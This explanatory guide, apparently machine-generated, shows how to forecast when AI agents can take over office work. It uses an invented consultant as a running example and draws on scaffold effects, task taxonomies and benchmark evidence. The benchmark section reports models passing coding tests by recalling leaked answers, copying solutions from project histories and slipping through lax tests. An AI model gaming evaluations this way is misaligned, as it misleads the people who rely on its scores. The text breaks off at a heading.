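# How to forecast AI agent capabilities from benchmarks, vendor reports, expert judgement, scenarios, trends and sensitivity analysis

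## What does a forecast of AI agent capability predict?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a file store or an email account, to take a series of actions towards a goal someone has set. A forecast of agent capability is a claim about what these systems will be able to do by some future date, usually with a probability attached. Governments, investors and AI companies rely on these forecasts, as does anyone deciding whether to hire help or wait for the software to improve.

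Suppose a self-employed consultant, who works alone advising small food manufacturers, spends about twelve hours a week on office work: looking things up, answering email, booking travel and keeping her accounts. (She and all figures about her are invented.) She is thinking of hiring a part-time assistant on a two-year contract from January 2027, but would rather not if an agent could soon do the work. She asks, "When will agents be able to run my office?" Nobody can answer this as it stands, because "agents", "able" and "run my office" could each mean several things.

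### A model and the software around it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. In an agent, the software around the model is called a scaffold, or harness, and gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the current literature uses "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms.

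Suppose the consultant asks an agent to check a bank statement against her receipts. The scaffold first assembles the model's input: her request, a list of the available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model returns text, which the scaffold interprets as either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it is a request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The scaffold shortens the record when it grows too long, and at some point ends the run. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that each of these steps is a design choice, and that the model retains nothing between steps except what the scaffold includes in its next input.

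Those choices can change a score a great deal. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

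OpenAI had an interest in that result. The gap in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is harder to discount, since ARC Prize runs the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, scored at best 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long records. The higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. That comparison suggests a rise of 92 points between the two models. With both in the standard scaffold, the rise is 55 points, which is still large, but a trend based on the 92-point figure would mix the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of changing the model.

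Puzzle games in which forgetting is penalised are probably an extreme case. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading. These tasks are closer to the consultant's work. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 after excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. One scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of these gaps. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the data did not support this. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, the choice of scaffold had only a modest effect on quality but a large effect on running time. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which covers scientific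 work, found no scaffold that consistently helped or hurt across models.

Evidence suggests that over several years, as models grow stronger, the model affects an agent's performance more than the scaffold does. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, reports that newer models raised the score of one unchanged coding scaffold from 49.0% to 73.2%, while three different scaffolds around Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 all scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are of similar strength, which may hold for someone choosing between current products.

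A forecast should say whether it concerns models or complete systems. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably 22 benchmarks rank each. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the variance from lasting differences between the things ranked, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from accidents of the test. A model's good fit with a particular scaffold counts as a lasting difference when ranking systems, but as an accident when ranking models. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Adding tasks without adding scaffolds would have raised the figures for models by at most 0.10. The consultant will buy a complete system, so the more reliable rankings apply to her.

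She still has to allow for capability elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through scaffolds, prompts and computing time. METR, an organisation that measures what agents can do, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks before running the main test, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A score obtained with less care can understate what the model could do. A score can also overstate what a buyer will get, if the product on sale is less well tuned than the system tested.

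### Three events, three dates

"Able" hides a second ambiguity. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate three stages that forecasts often run together:

- **Capability existence**: a system with the capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
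- **Operational deployment**: the capability is part of widely used products or workflows.
- **Societal transformation onset**: the capability begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the stages also apply to bookkeeping. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when the capability will exist and the economist is predicting when it will have major effects. Similarly, one forecaster might tell the consultant "2027", meaning that some laboratory will have an agent that can keep her accounts, and another might say "2029", meaning that she will be able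 to buy it at a price she would pay.

The time between these stages is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. The factory example is about the gap between use and measurable gains, and the ChatGPT example is about the gap between launch and use, so agents could be adopted quickly and still take a long time to produce measurable gains. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised access to a few organisations first and to paying subscribers within days. The gap between a capability's existence and its launch is harder to date because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, outsiders know little about the systems that AI companies use internally.

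Sorting forecasts by stage tells the consultant which ones to read. She needs forecasts about deployment, because she cannot use an agent that exists only in a laboratory and need not wait for labour statistics to change. Sorting does not remove all disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

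### Making the question precise

"Run my office" is too broad to forecast, so she starts with one task, her monthly accounts. The agent must match each line of the bank statement to a receipt or an invoice, put it in the right tax category and list whatever is missing.

Next she needs a readiness threshold, which is the success rate, cost and degree of supervision at which an agent counts as able to do the work for her. She settles on no wrong entries in 95% of months, a cost of at most $40 a month, and at most one question to her about each month's accounts. Much of the published evidence uses a lower success rate than hers. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours is expected to fail about half of tasks that long, so the figure doesn't show that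 she can hand over four-hour jobs. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measure, warns that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are costly or hard to spot.

She sets the date at 31 December 2028, when the assistant's contract would end. She still needs a resolution criterion, the observable fact that will settle whether the event happened. In the first week of January 2029 she will choose one agent that was on general sale at her price by the deadline, give it the records of 60 past months, and compare the results with the books her accountant approved. If at least 57 months match and the agent has kept to her limit on questions, the answer is yes.

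Even then, the test result may not show whether an agent's true success rate meets the threshold, so the forecast is strictly about the test result. If the months are independent, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% has about a 65% chance of making no more than three mistakes in 60 and passing, and an agent with a true rate of 90% still has about a 14% chance.

Precise criteria can also make a forecast too narrow. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, need criteria that anyone can verify. Sarma and colleagues think this narrows the target and so probably makes market forecasts for AGI earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Similarly, an agent that passes the consultant's accounts test may be very bad at rebooking a cancelled train. An early "yes" on that test is therefore weak evidence about the office as a whole, and she needs a separate question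 for each of her other task categories.

The answer to the question she has written is a single probability. For planning she would do better with a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over all the possible dates, "never" included. It might look like this:

| Date | Chance that an agent on sale could pass by then (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 10% |
| End of 2027 | 40% |
| End of 2028 | 60% |
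| End of 2029 | 72% |
| End of 2030 | 80% |

The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that no agent ever passes. The median is the date when the chance that an agent has passed reaches 50%, here about the middle of 2028 if each year's probability is spread evenly over the year. An interval is a range of dates with a stated chance of containing the true date. Her 50% interval runs from the middle of 2027, when the chance reaches 25%, to about May 2030, when it reaches 75%. An 80% interval would start at the end of 2026 and end beyond the dates in the table.

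She needs more than the median to decide on the contract. Another forecaster might have the same median but put the chance at 5% by the end of 2027 and 95% by the end of 2028. With those figures, she could sign the contract and expect to need the assistant for at least the first year. Her own figures give a 40% chance that an agent could do the accounts before the second year begins, which is a good reason to ask for a break clause.

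### Where the probabilities come from

Six kinds of evidence can inform a table like hers. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, show directly what a particular system did. Their tasks are usually tidier than those in an actual office, and Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for systems' tendency to do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. Time-series analysis extends past results into the future. It gives a rate of improvement but cannot establish that the rate will last, and even the starting point may be uncertain. For example, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

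Vendor reports are statements by a company about a system it builds or sells. They can cover unreleased systems and customers' usage, which outsiders can't observe, but the company chooses which results to publish and how to obtain them. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gave the 99.9% figure for ARC-AGI-3.

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability judgements from experts, and is unrelated to capability elicitation. It can draw on knowledge of technical obstacles that no dataset contains. Sarma and colleagues caution that answers change with the wording of the question and that experts have no track record of forecasting AGI.

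A scenario is an internally consistent account of a possible future. Scenarios are useful for considering breaks in a trend, such as a law against letting agents file tax returns, but describing such a law doesn't show how likely it is. Sensitivity analysis means changing a forecast's inputs or form and measuring how much the result changes. It adds no observations of agents, but it can show how weakly supported a predicted date is. METR gives the example of an AI Futures Project model in which changing one parameter, for which there is little data, can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

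## How are one user's needs divided into task categories?

The consultant spends twelve hours a week on office work, and the monthly accounts take up only part of that time. One broad question about the rest would average over jobs that agents can already do and jobs they may not manage for years. If she asked a separate question about every job, she would have no evidence for most of them, since nobody has tested agents on tasks as specific as chasing a late invoice from a jam maker. Forecasters usually compromise by grouping tasks into categories, each containing tasks similar enough to forecast together.

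### Why one forecast for all agents is too broad

AI has improved faster at some kinds of work than others. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had language models from three companies estimate how much of each American occupation AI could do at four stages of AI development. The last two stages were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and agents. On a 100-point scale, the step from reasoning models to agents added about 19 points for miscellaneous office support workers but only 8 for proofreaders, presumably because the earlier models could already correct a text but couldn't operate an office's software. The estimates are based on written descriptions of each stage, not on tests, and the three companies' models disagreed most about how much agents had added, so the estimates are reasonable evidence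 that the gains were uneven but weak evidence of their size.

The better product can also depend on the task. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, asked 31 people to try two commercial agents, Operator (from OpenAI) and Manus. On a 100-point usability questionnaire, people scored Manus 21 points above Operator for making slides and 11 points below it for planning a holiday. Each average came from only 9 to 13 people, so the gaps are rough estimates.

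The unevenness may well continue. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, an undated research proposal, notes that developers may train new models more on code than on other abilities, so patterns that held among older models can fail for newer ones. Separate categories also let the consultant use each piece of evidence where it applies. A coding test is relevant to her spreadsheets but is poor evidence about whether an agent will remember a promise she made to a client three weeks ago.

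### What companies sell

One way to divide a user's needs into categories is by the uses that companies advertise. Shome and colleagues collected 102 products marketed to general users as AI agents and sorted their advertised uses into three groups. Orchestration means operating other software for the user. Creation means producing things such as documents, slides and websites. Insight means finding information, analysing it and making recommendations. A product could count under several uses.

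| Group | Advertised uses, with number of products |
|---|---|
| Orchestration | Automation (36), operating an interface or issuing commands (18) |
| Creation | Writing (25), websites and apps (3), audio (2), presentations (2), images (2) |
| Insight | Information retrieval (98), recommendations (44), data analysis (31), synthesis (17), evaluation (6), personalisation (2) |

Companies claim that nearly every product finds information, so this category does little to distinguish them. The counts reflect how companies describe their products, and some of the descriptions are generous. For example, the table lists Netflix under recommendations. The researchers also left out tools for programmers and specialists, so the count of 3 for websites and apps doesn't mean that few agents write software.

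They then tested whether ordinary users could get what the advertisements promised. Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from a set of three, one per group: planning a three-day holiday (orchestration), making slides for a ten-minute talk (creation), and deciding how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development (insight). None of the participants had used an agent before. The researchers had chosen tasks they knew were feasible, and participants generally completed them with reasonable success. Even so, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot.

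The study identified five recurring problems:

- People misjudged what the agents could do and what they needed to be told.
- The agents presumed trust, for example by expecting account passwords, without having earned it.
- They did not adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved.
- They produced more messages and logs than people could follow.
- They often failed to notice that they were stuck.

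This means the consultant may be unable to get an agent to do a task it is capable of. She shouldn't expect a failure rate of 14 in 31, though, because the participants were beginners, Operator has since become part of another product, and some of the errors did not stop people from finishing.

Categories drawn from advertisements leave out work that no company has thought of selling. For example, several products in the survey are advertised for writing emails, but the taxonomy has no category for keeping up a correspondence over a month.

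### What people delegate

Records of use show what people ask agents to do. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, studied the agent in Comet, the company's web browser. They grouped a sample of requests by meaning and corrected the groups by hand. Software then sorted every agent request that 100,000 users made between July and October 2025 into topics, subtopics and 90 tasks. On 1,000 requests with known labels, it chose the right topic 89% of the time and the right task 81%.

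Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning and research for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. Ten of the 90 tasks made up 55% of requests, and the most common, help with course exercises, made up 9%. Comet had opened to university students in September, around the start of term, which probably raised that share. Only 30% of all requests were for professional purposes, so these figures would be a poor basis for weighting the consultant's categories.

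Even the professional requests are an incomplete guide to her week:

- The study excluded company accounts.
- It counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application. A plain web search did not count, and web searches make up much of her work of finding information.
- It dropped requests that set off more than one such action. These were rare, but they may be the ones most like her longer jobs.
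- It measured requests, not hours. A request that saves a minute counts as much as one that saves an afternoon.

For a forecaster, the most serious gap in the logs is the tasks that users do not yet attempt. Someone who doubts that an agent can negotiate a delivery date won't ask it to, so that work won't appear in the logs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that users may also break up a job and hand over only the parts they trust an agent with. The mix of tasks will change as agents improve and more cautious people start using them. People who got access at the July launch made on average nine times as many agent requests as those who got it in October, so the logs mostly reflect enthusiasts.

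### What jobs consist of

A list of everything people do at work avoids that gap. O\*NET, a US government database, describes the tasks in each occupation, including tasks nobody has tried to give to an agent. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two language models to rate 18,796 of these tasks by how fully agents available in October 2026 could take them over.

| Level | Who does what | Share of tasks |
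|---|---|---|
| L0, no meaningful role | The agent cannot do or much speed up any substantial part | 25.9% |
| L1, augmentation | A person does the task, with AI help at each step | 24.1% |
| L2, partial delegation | The agent does substantial parts alone, but a person must do an essential step or check the work | 47.6% |
| L3, full delegation | The agent does the whole task, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result | 2.4% |

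The models also labelled each task with any barriers to delegating it to an agent, and a task could have several. A physical barrier means the task requires someone to be present or handle something. Accountability means a law, licence or liability requires a person to do the work or sign it. Trust means the task depends on trust, care or persuasion in person. Access means the task depends on systems, data or places an agent would not normally reach. Among professionals, with tasks weighted by importance and frequency, access affected 64% of the work, trust 50% and accountability 45%. In clerical work, accountability affected 11% and trust 18%, and clerical work had the largest share of fully delegable tasks.

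Knowing the barriers helps the consultant because a better model may not remove them. She could solve many access problems by giving an agent a login, if she were willing. She can't change a rule that requires her signature, so for tasks under such a rule she should watch for changes in the law rather than benchmark scores.

The index is probably a better guide to which kinds of work agents can take over than to how much. Weighted by world employment, 35% of task time was at least partly delegable by one model's ratings and 51% by the other's. The published index uses the lower rating wherever the two differ. The ratings also changed with the wording of the instructions. When the researchers told the stricter model that it was a coding agent, it rated 57% of a 1,500-task sample L2 or higher, up from 38%. A group led by one of the two authors rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers,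 and matched the combined rating on 71% of them.

Whole tasks can also be too broad a unit. Dominski and colleagues had a language model split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks, about five each, and estimate each subtask's share of the time. For example, the tax preparers' task of preparing returns for individuals or small businesses includes gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising submission.

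They rated each subtask on three questions. A is the percentage of its time that AI could save. B is whether AI could complete it to a professional standard without a person, scored 0 or 100. C is whether people keep an advantage in it, because it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement, also scored 0 or 100. They averaged each rating over the task's subtasks, weighted by time, and combined the averages into a score:

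Exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

Suppose, for illustration, that talking to the client takes 15% of the time on a tax return, authorising it takes 5%, and an agent can do everything else. The time-weighted average for B is then 80, which suggests that the agent can do most of the work. The return still stays at L2 on the delegation scale, because a person has to do two essential steps. The average is more useful for estimating how many hours someone could save, while the L2 rating is more useful for deciding whether they can hand over the whole return.

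Occupational lists also have gaps. O\*NET describes American jobs one at a time, while the consultant does the work of an adviser, a bookkeeper and a secretary in the same afternoon. The lists describe work as people did it before agents, so they omit most of the work that agents create, such as checking what an agent has done.

### The consultant's five categories

For four weeks she keeps a diary of each office job and how long it took, including jobs she would never have thought of delegating. She then groups the jobs by when an agent is likely to become ready for them and by what kind of evidence applies. She uses the published taxonomies as a checklist.

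The user splits her email work into two categories. A single reply counts as writing, but managing correspondence over weeks gets its own category because it involves remembering who promised what, noticing that someone has gone quiet and deciding when to follow up. Comet's logs have a subtopic for email, but its tasks are single actions such as searching, drafting, sending and deleting.

She writes a readiness threshold for each category, as she did for the accounts, and estimates the chance that an agent on sale will meet it by the end of 2028. All the figures are illustrative. The 0.6 for websites and apps comes from combining several sources, and the other four are quicker guesses.

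| Category | Example | Share of hours | Chance of being ready | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Checking a food-labelling rule | 30% | 0.9 | 27% |
| Writing | Drafting a report for a client | 20% | 0.9 | 18% |
| Data and code | Matching receipts to a bank statement | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Using websites and apps | Booking a train and a hotel | 15% | 0.6 | 9% |
| Managing correspondence over weeks | Getting three suppliers to agree on a date | 15% | 0.4 | 6% |
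| Total | | 100% | | 76% |

The choice of five categories is a judgement. If she split "using websites and apps" into travel, tax forms and online orders, each forecast would be more specific, but she would have less evidence for each. If she merged "using websites and apps" with writing, the strong evidence about writing would make her too confident about bookings.

### Most of the hours, or all of them?

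The total in the last column is her expected coverage, the average share of her hours in categories that will be ready. It comes to 76%, or about 9.1 of her 12 hours a week. That is a different quantity from the chance that agents will be able to do everything. If the five categories are independent, so that the readiness of one tells her nothing about the others, the chance that all five will be ready is:

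0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.16

So the same forecasts give 76% coverage and a 16% chance of complete readiness. Someone might cancel the plan to hire an assistant after hearing only the first number, or ignore agents altogether after hearing only the second.

The categories are unlikely to be independent, and without that assumption the chance of complete readiness could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. It can't exceed 40% because correspondence must be ready, and the chance of that is 40%. It can be zero because the five categories' chances of not being ready are 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. These add up to 140%, which is more than 100%, so the failures could be spread out so that at least one category is always missing.

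Her true figure is probably above 16%. The same models power agents in all five categories, so a better model is likely to help in several at once. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting* suggests forecasting abilities that many tasks share, such as sticking to a goal over a long sequence and using tools accurately. If agents got better at sticking to a goal, they would probably improve at both bookings and correspondence. The proposal has no results, so it doesn't show how closely the categories are linked. The figure would be below 16% only if some categories advanced at the expense of others, perhaps because developers put their effort into code and neglected the rest. That seems less likely than shared progress.

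Suppose the link is as strong as it can be, and the categories always become ready in the same order, from the most likely to the least. She would then face these outcomes at the end of 2028:

| Categories ready | Hours covered | Chance (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 40% |
| All except correspondence | 85% | 20% |
| Finding information, writing, data and code | 70% | 20% |
| Finding information and writing | 50% | 10% |
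| None | 0% | 10% |

The average is still 76%, because expected coverage does not depend on how the categories are linked. But the links do affect the risk of low coverage. In this table, she has a 20% chance that agents will cover half her hours or less, compared with about 12% if the categories are independent. Strong links make both complete success and near-complete failure more likely.

### Five steps in one job

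The same multiplication applies within a single job. To arrange a visit to a client, an agent has to find the proposed date in an email, check it against her calendar, choose a train, buy the ticket and write back to confirm. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the failures are independent, it completes the job 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. It would complete a job with twenty such steps 12% of the time. To complete the five-step job 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time.

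The success rate for the whole job also depends on whether failures at different steps coincide. If they all fall on the same occasions, for example because the agent can't cope with one client's confusing emails, it completes the whole job 90% of the time. If they never coincide, it does so 50% of the time. A success rate for single steps is therefore a poor basis for forecasting a whole job unless someone has also observed how the failures cluster.

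In the delegability index, full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Longer tasks tend to combine several steps, and a single step that needs a person keeps the whole task at L2. Language models estimated both the task time and the level in the same answer, so the result is based on model estimates rather than timings of real agents.

**Error recovery** can greatly increase the agent's chance of completing the whole job. Suppose the agent notices half of its failed steps and retries them, with the same 90% chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 94.5%, and its rate for the whole job rises from 59% to 75%. If it notices every failure and gets one more try, it completes the job 95% of the time. The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first and that the mistake can be undone. Some mistakes can't be, such as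 buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day.

The agents in the usability study were not good at noticing when something had gone wrong. Operator often froze on websites without an error message, and some participants did not realise there was a problem. Manus recommended courses that did not exist. Corrections could also be slow. One participant thought that removing a block of text from a slide took longer than making the other seven slides. Shome and colleagues propose measuring how often agents stall or loop and how long recovery takes, as well as whether they can do the task. The consultant would learn more about a five-step job from those figures than from a single success rate.

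**Human checking** is the other way to catch errors, but it uses up some of the time saved. If agents take over 9.1 hours of her work and checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work herself, she gains 6.8 hours. Checking time will vary by category. She can check a labelling rule in a minute if the agent gives her the link, but she may have to reread a client's whole correspondence to find out whether the agent overlooked a question.

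In the delegability study, people and models mostly agreed that an agent could do the tasks but disagreed about whether someone had to check the results. The human raters judged 50 of the 300 tasks fully delegable, and the models' combined rating put 42 of those at partial delegation. The consultant avoids this disagreement by stating the amount of supervision in each readiness threshold.

### Jobs that cross categories

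Many jobs span more than one category. The usability study classed slide-making as creation, but Operator often failed at it because it could not get into or control an online slide editor, which is an orchestration problem. It kept asking people to take over and sign in. Someone forecasting "creation" from an agent's ability to write and design would have missed the reason for the failure.

The consultant therefore counts hours by step but judges the agent's readiness by whole job. In her diary, the time spent choosing a train and buying the ticket goes under websites and apps, and the confirmation email goes under writing. This keeps each category's share of her hours accurate. But if the agent can write the email and can't buy the ticket, she has to come back in the middle, work out what it has done and finish the booking, so she saves less time than the table shows for writing. The 76%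 is therefore somewhat optimistic for jobs that cross categories.

*Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting* suggests another way to handle long jobs, which is to forecast how many checkpoints an agent will pass instead of whether it will finish. This would show progress on jobs that agents still fail. But an agent may take a route that skips the checkpoints, and the last checkpoint may be much harder than the rest, so an agent that passes four out of five could still be years from being able to finish the job.

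Her monthly accounts have this problem. The job starts on the bank's website, where she downloads the statement, and ends with emails to suppliers about missing invoices. She gives the agent the records in her test, so an agent could pass it and still get stuck at the bank's login page. Her 60% for that test is also lower than the 80% for data and code as a whole, because she accepts almost no wrong entries in the accounts. She can accept an error or two in a draft client spreadsheet, because she reads every one before it goes out.

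## What do benchmark scores say about real work?

The consultant guessed most of the chances in her table of five categories. Benchmarks are the natural place to look for better estimates, but she needs to know how a test works before she can apply its score to her office.

### How a benchmark is built

An agent benchmark consists of a set of tasks, an environment for the agent to work in, a scorer, a scaffold and a budget. OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, is a typical example. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each OSWorld task as a written instruction, a saved copy of a computer with certain files and programs open, and a script that inspects the computer afterwards. The agent looks at screenshots, clicks and types until it finishes, something crashes or it runs out of steps.

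The tasks in OSWorld took people about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduces a successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the company's guidelines, collect evidence from an email account and a bank's website, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The agent can take up to 500 steps. The scorer compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. Scripts do most of the checking, and a language model with a yes-or-no checklist determines about 12% of the total score.

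A score is therefore the share of these tasks that one model completed with one scaffold and one budget, as judged by one scorer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as the output of a pipeline rather than a direct observation of capability.

This control makes results easier to reproduce and compare. OSWorld 2.0 uses its own copies of 31 websites, so a redesign at a real bank can't change the task, and someone else can repeat the test a year later. Every model faces the same tasks, and each result has a date and often a cost. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about $72 per task, which is more than the consultant would pay for a month's accounts.

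### Matching benchmarks to the five categories

Nobody designed these tests with a small consultancy in mind, so she looks for the nearest match in each category.

She can use AA-AnalystAgent for data, and partly for finding information. Its questions require figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as the amount California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's own result dated 17 November 2026, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

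For writing, the nearest match is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work graded by experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts by February. But the grading is less exact than "parity" suggests, since Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a reference subset.

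*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a much harder test of professional work, appeared on 2 November. It covers eleven fields, including finance, law and software engineering, and the best model in the first round scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November. Nearly every model in the first round scored zero in finance, where an agent had to search about 2,000 files on a private-equity deal. The consultant's bookkeeping is far simpler, so she can infer little about it from those scores.

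| Category | Nearest benchmark | Recent score | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | AA-AnalystAgent | 62.5% right on all five attempts (17 November 2026) | Searching the open web |
| Writing | GDPval | Parity with experts (February 2026) | Gathering the material |
| Data and code | AA-AnalystAgent, GDPx | 62.5%, as above; 12% across all eleven fields (2 November 2026) | Routine bookkeeping |
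| Using websites and apps | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% of tasks completed (June 2026) | Live websites |
| Managing correspondence over weeks | None | None | |

The OSWorld 2.0 figure is for Claude Opus 4.8. Stronger models have come out since June, so the figure probably understates what agents can do now.

For correspondence, she finds only benchmarks that cover part of the work. TheAgentCompany puts an agent in a simulated software firm with simulated colleagues. τ²-bench has the agent guide a simulated customer through a service problem, and Vending-Bench 2 has it run a vending business with difficult suppliers and late deliveries.

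### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Agents can score that high without being close to mastering the work it tests. Leading agents complete 79% to 83% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, but *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the same agents complete at most about a fifth of its longer tasks.

A benchmark can quickly stop being informative. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The consultant's forecast runs to the end of 2028, and this may well happen before then to a benchmark she starts following today.

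### Faulty and leaked tasks

Bad tasks also distort scores most near the top. SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-bench Pro, consists of 500 bug reports from open-source software. The model sees the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

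OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. That ceiling may explain much of the apparent slowdown.

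Models can also pass faulty tasks by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one its reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems.

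OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the tasks broken (27.4%), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, others were so lax that an unfinished fix would pass, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. Even on the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones by luck, through lax tests or because it had seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions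 from the projects' histories.

OpenAI may have had other reasons to retire SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder points out that a leaked benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and it reversed its own advice after its second audit.

Computer-use benchmarks have similar faults. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The error rate ranged from zero in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, to 21.7% on WebArena and AssistantBench, which test web tasks. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. On AssistantBench, an agent failed after it ran into a search engine error and then a test for bots. The study covered only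 recorded failures, so it doesn't show how many recorded successes were also wrong.

### Full completion or partial credit

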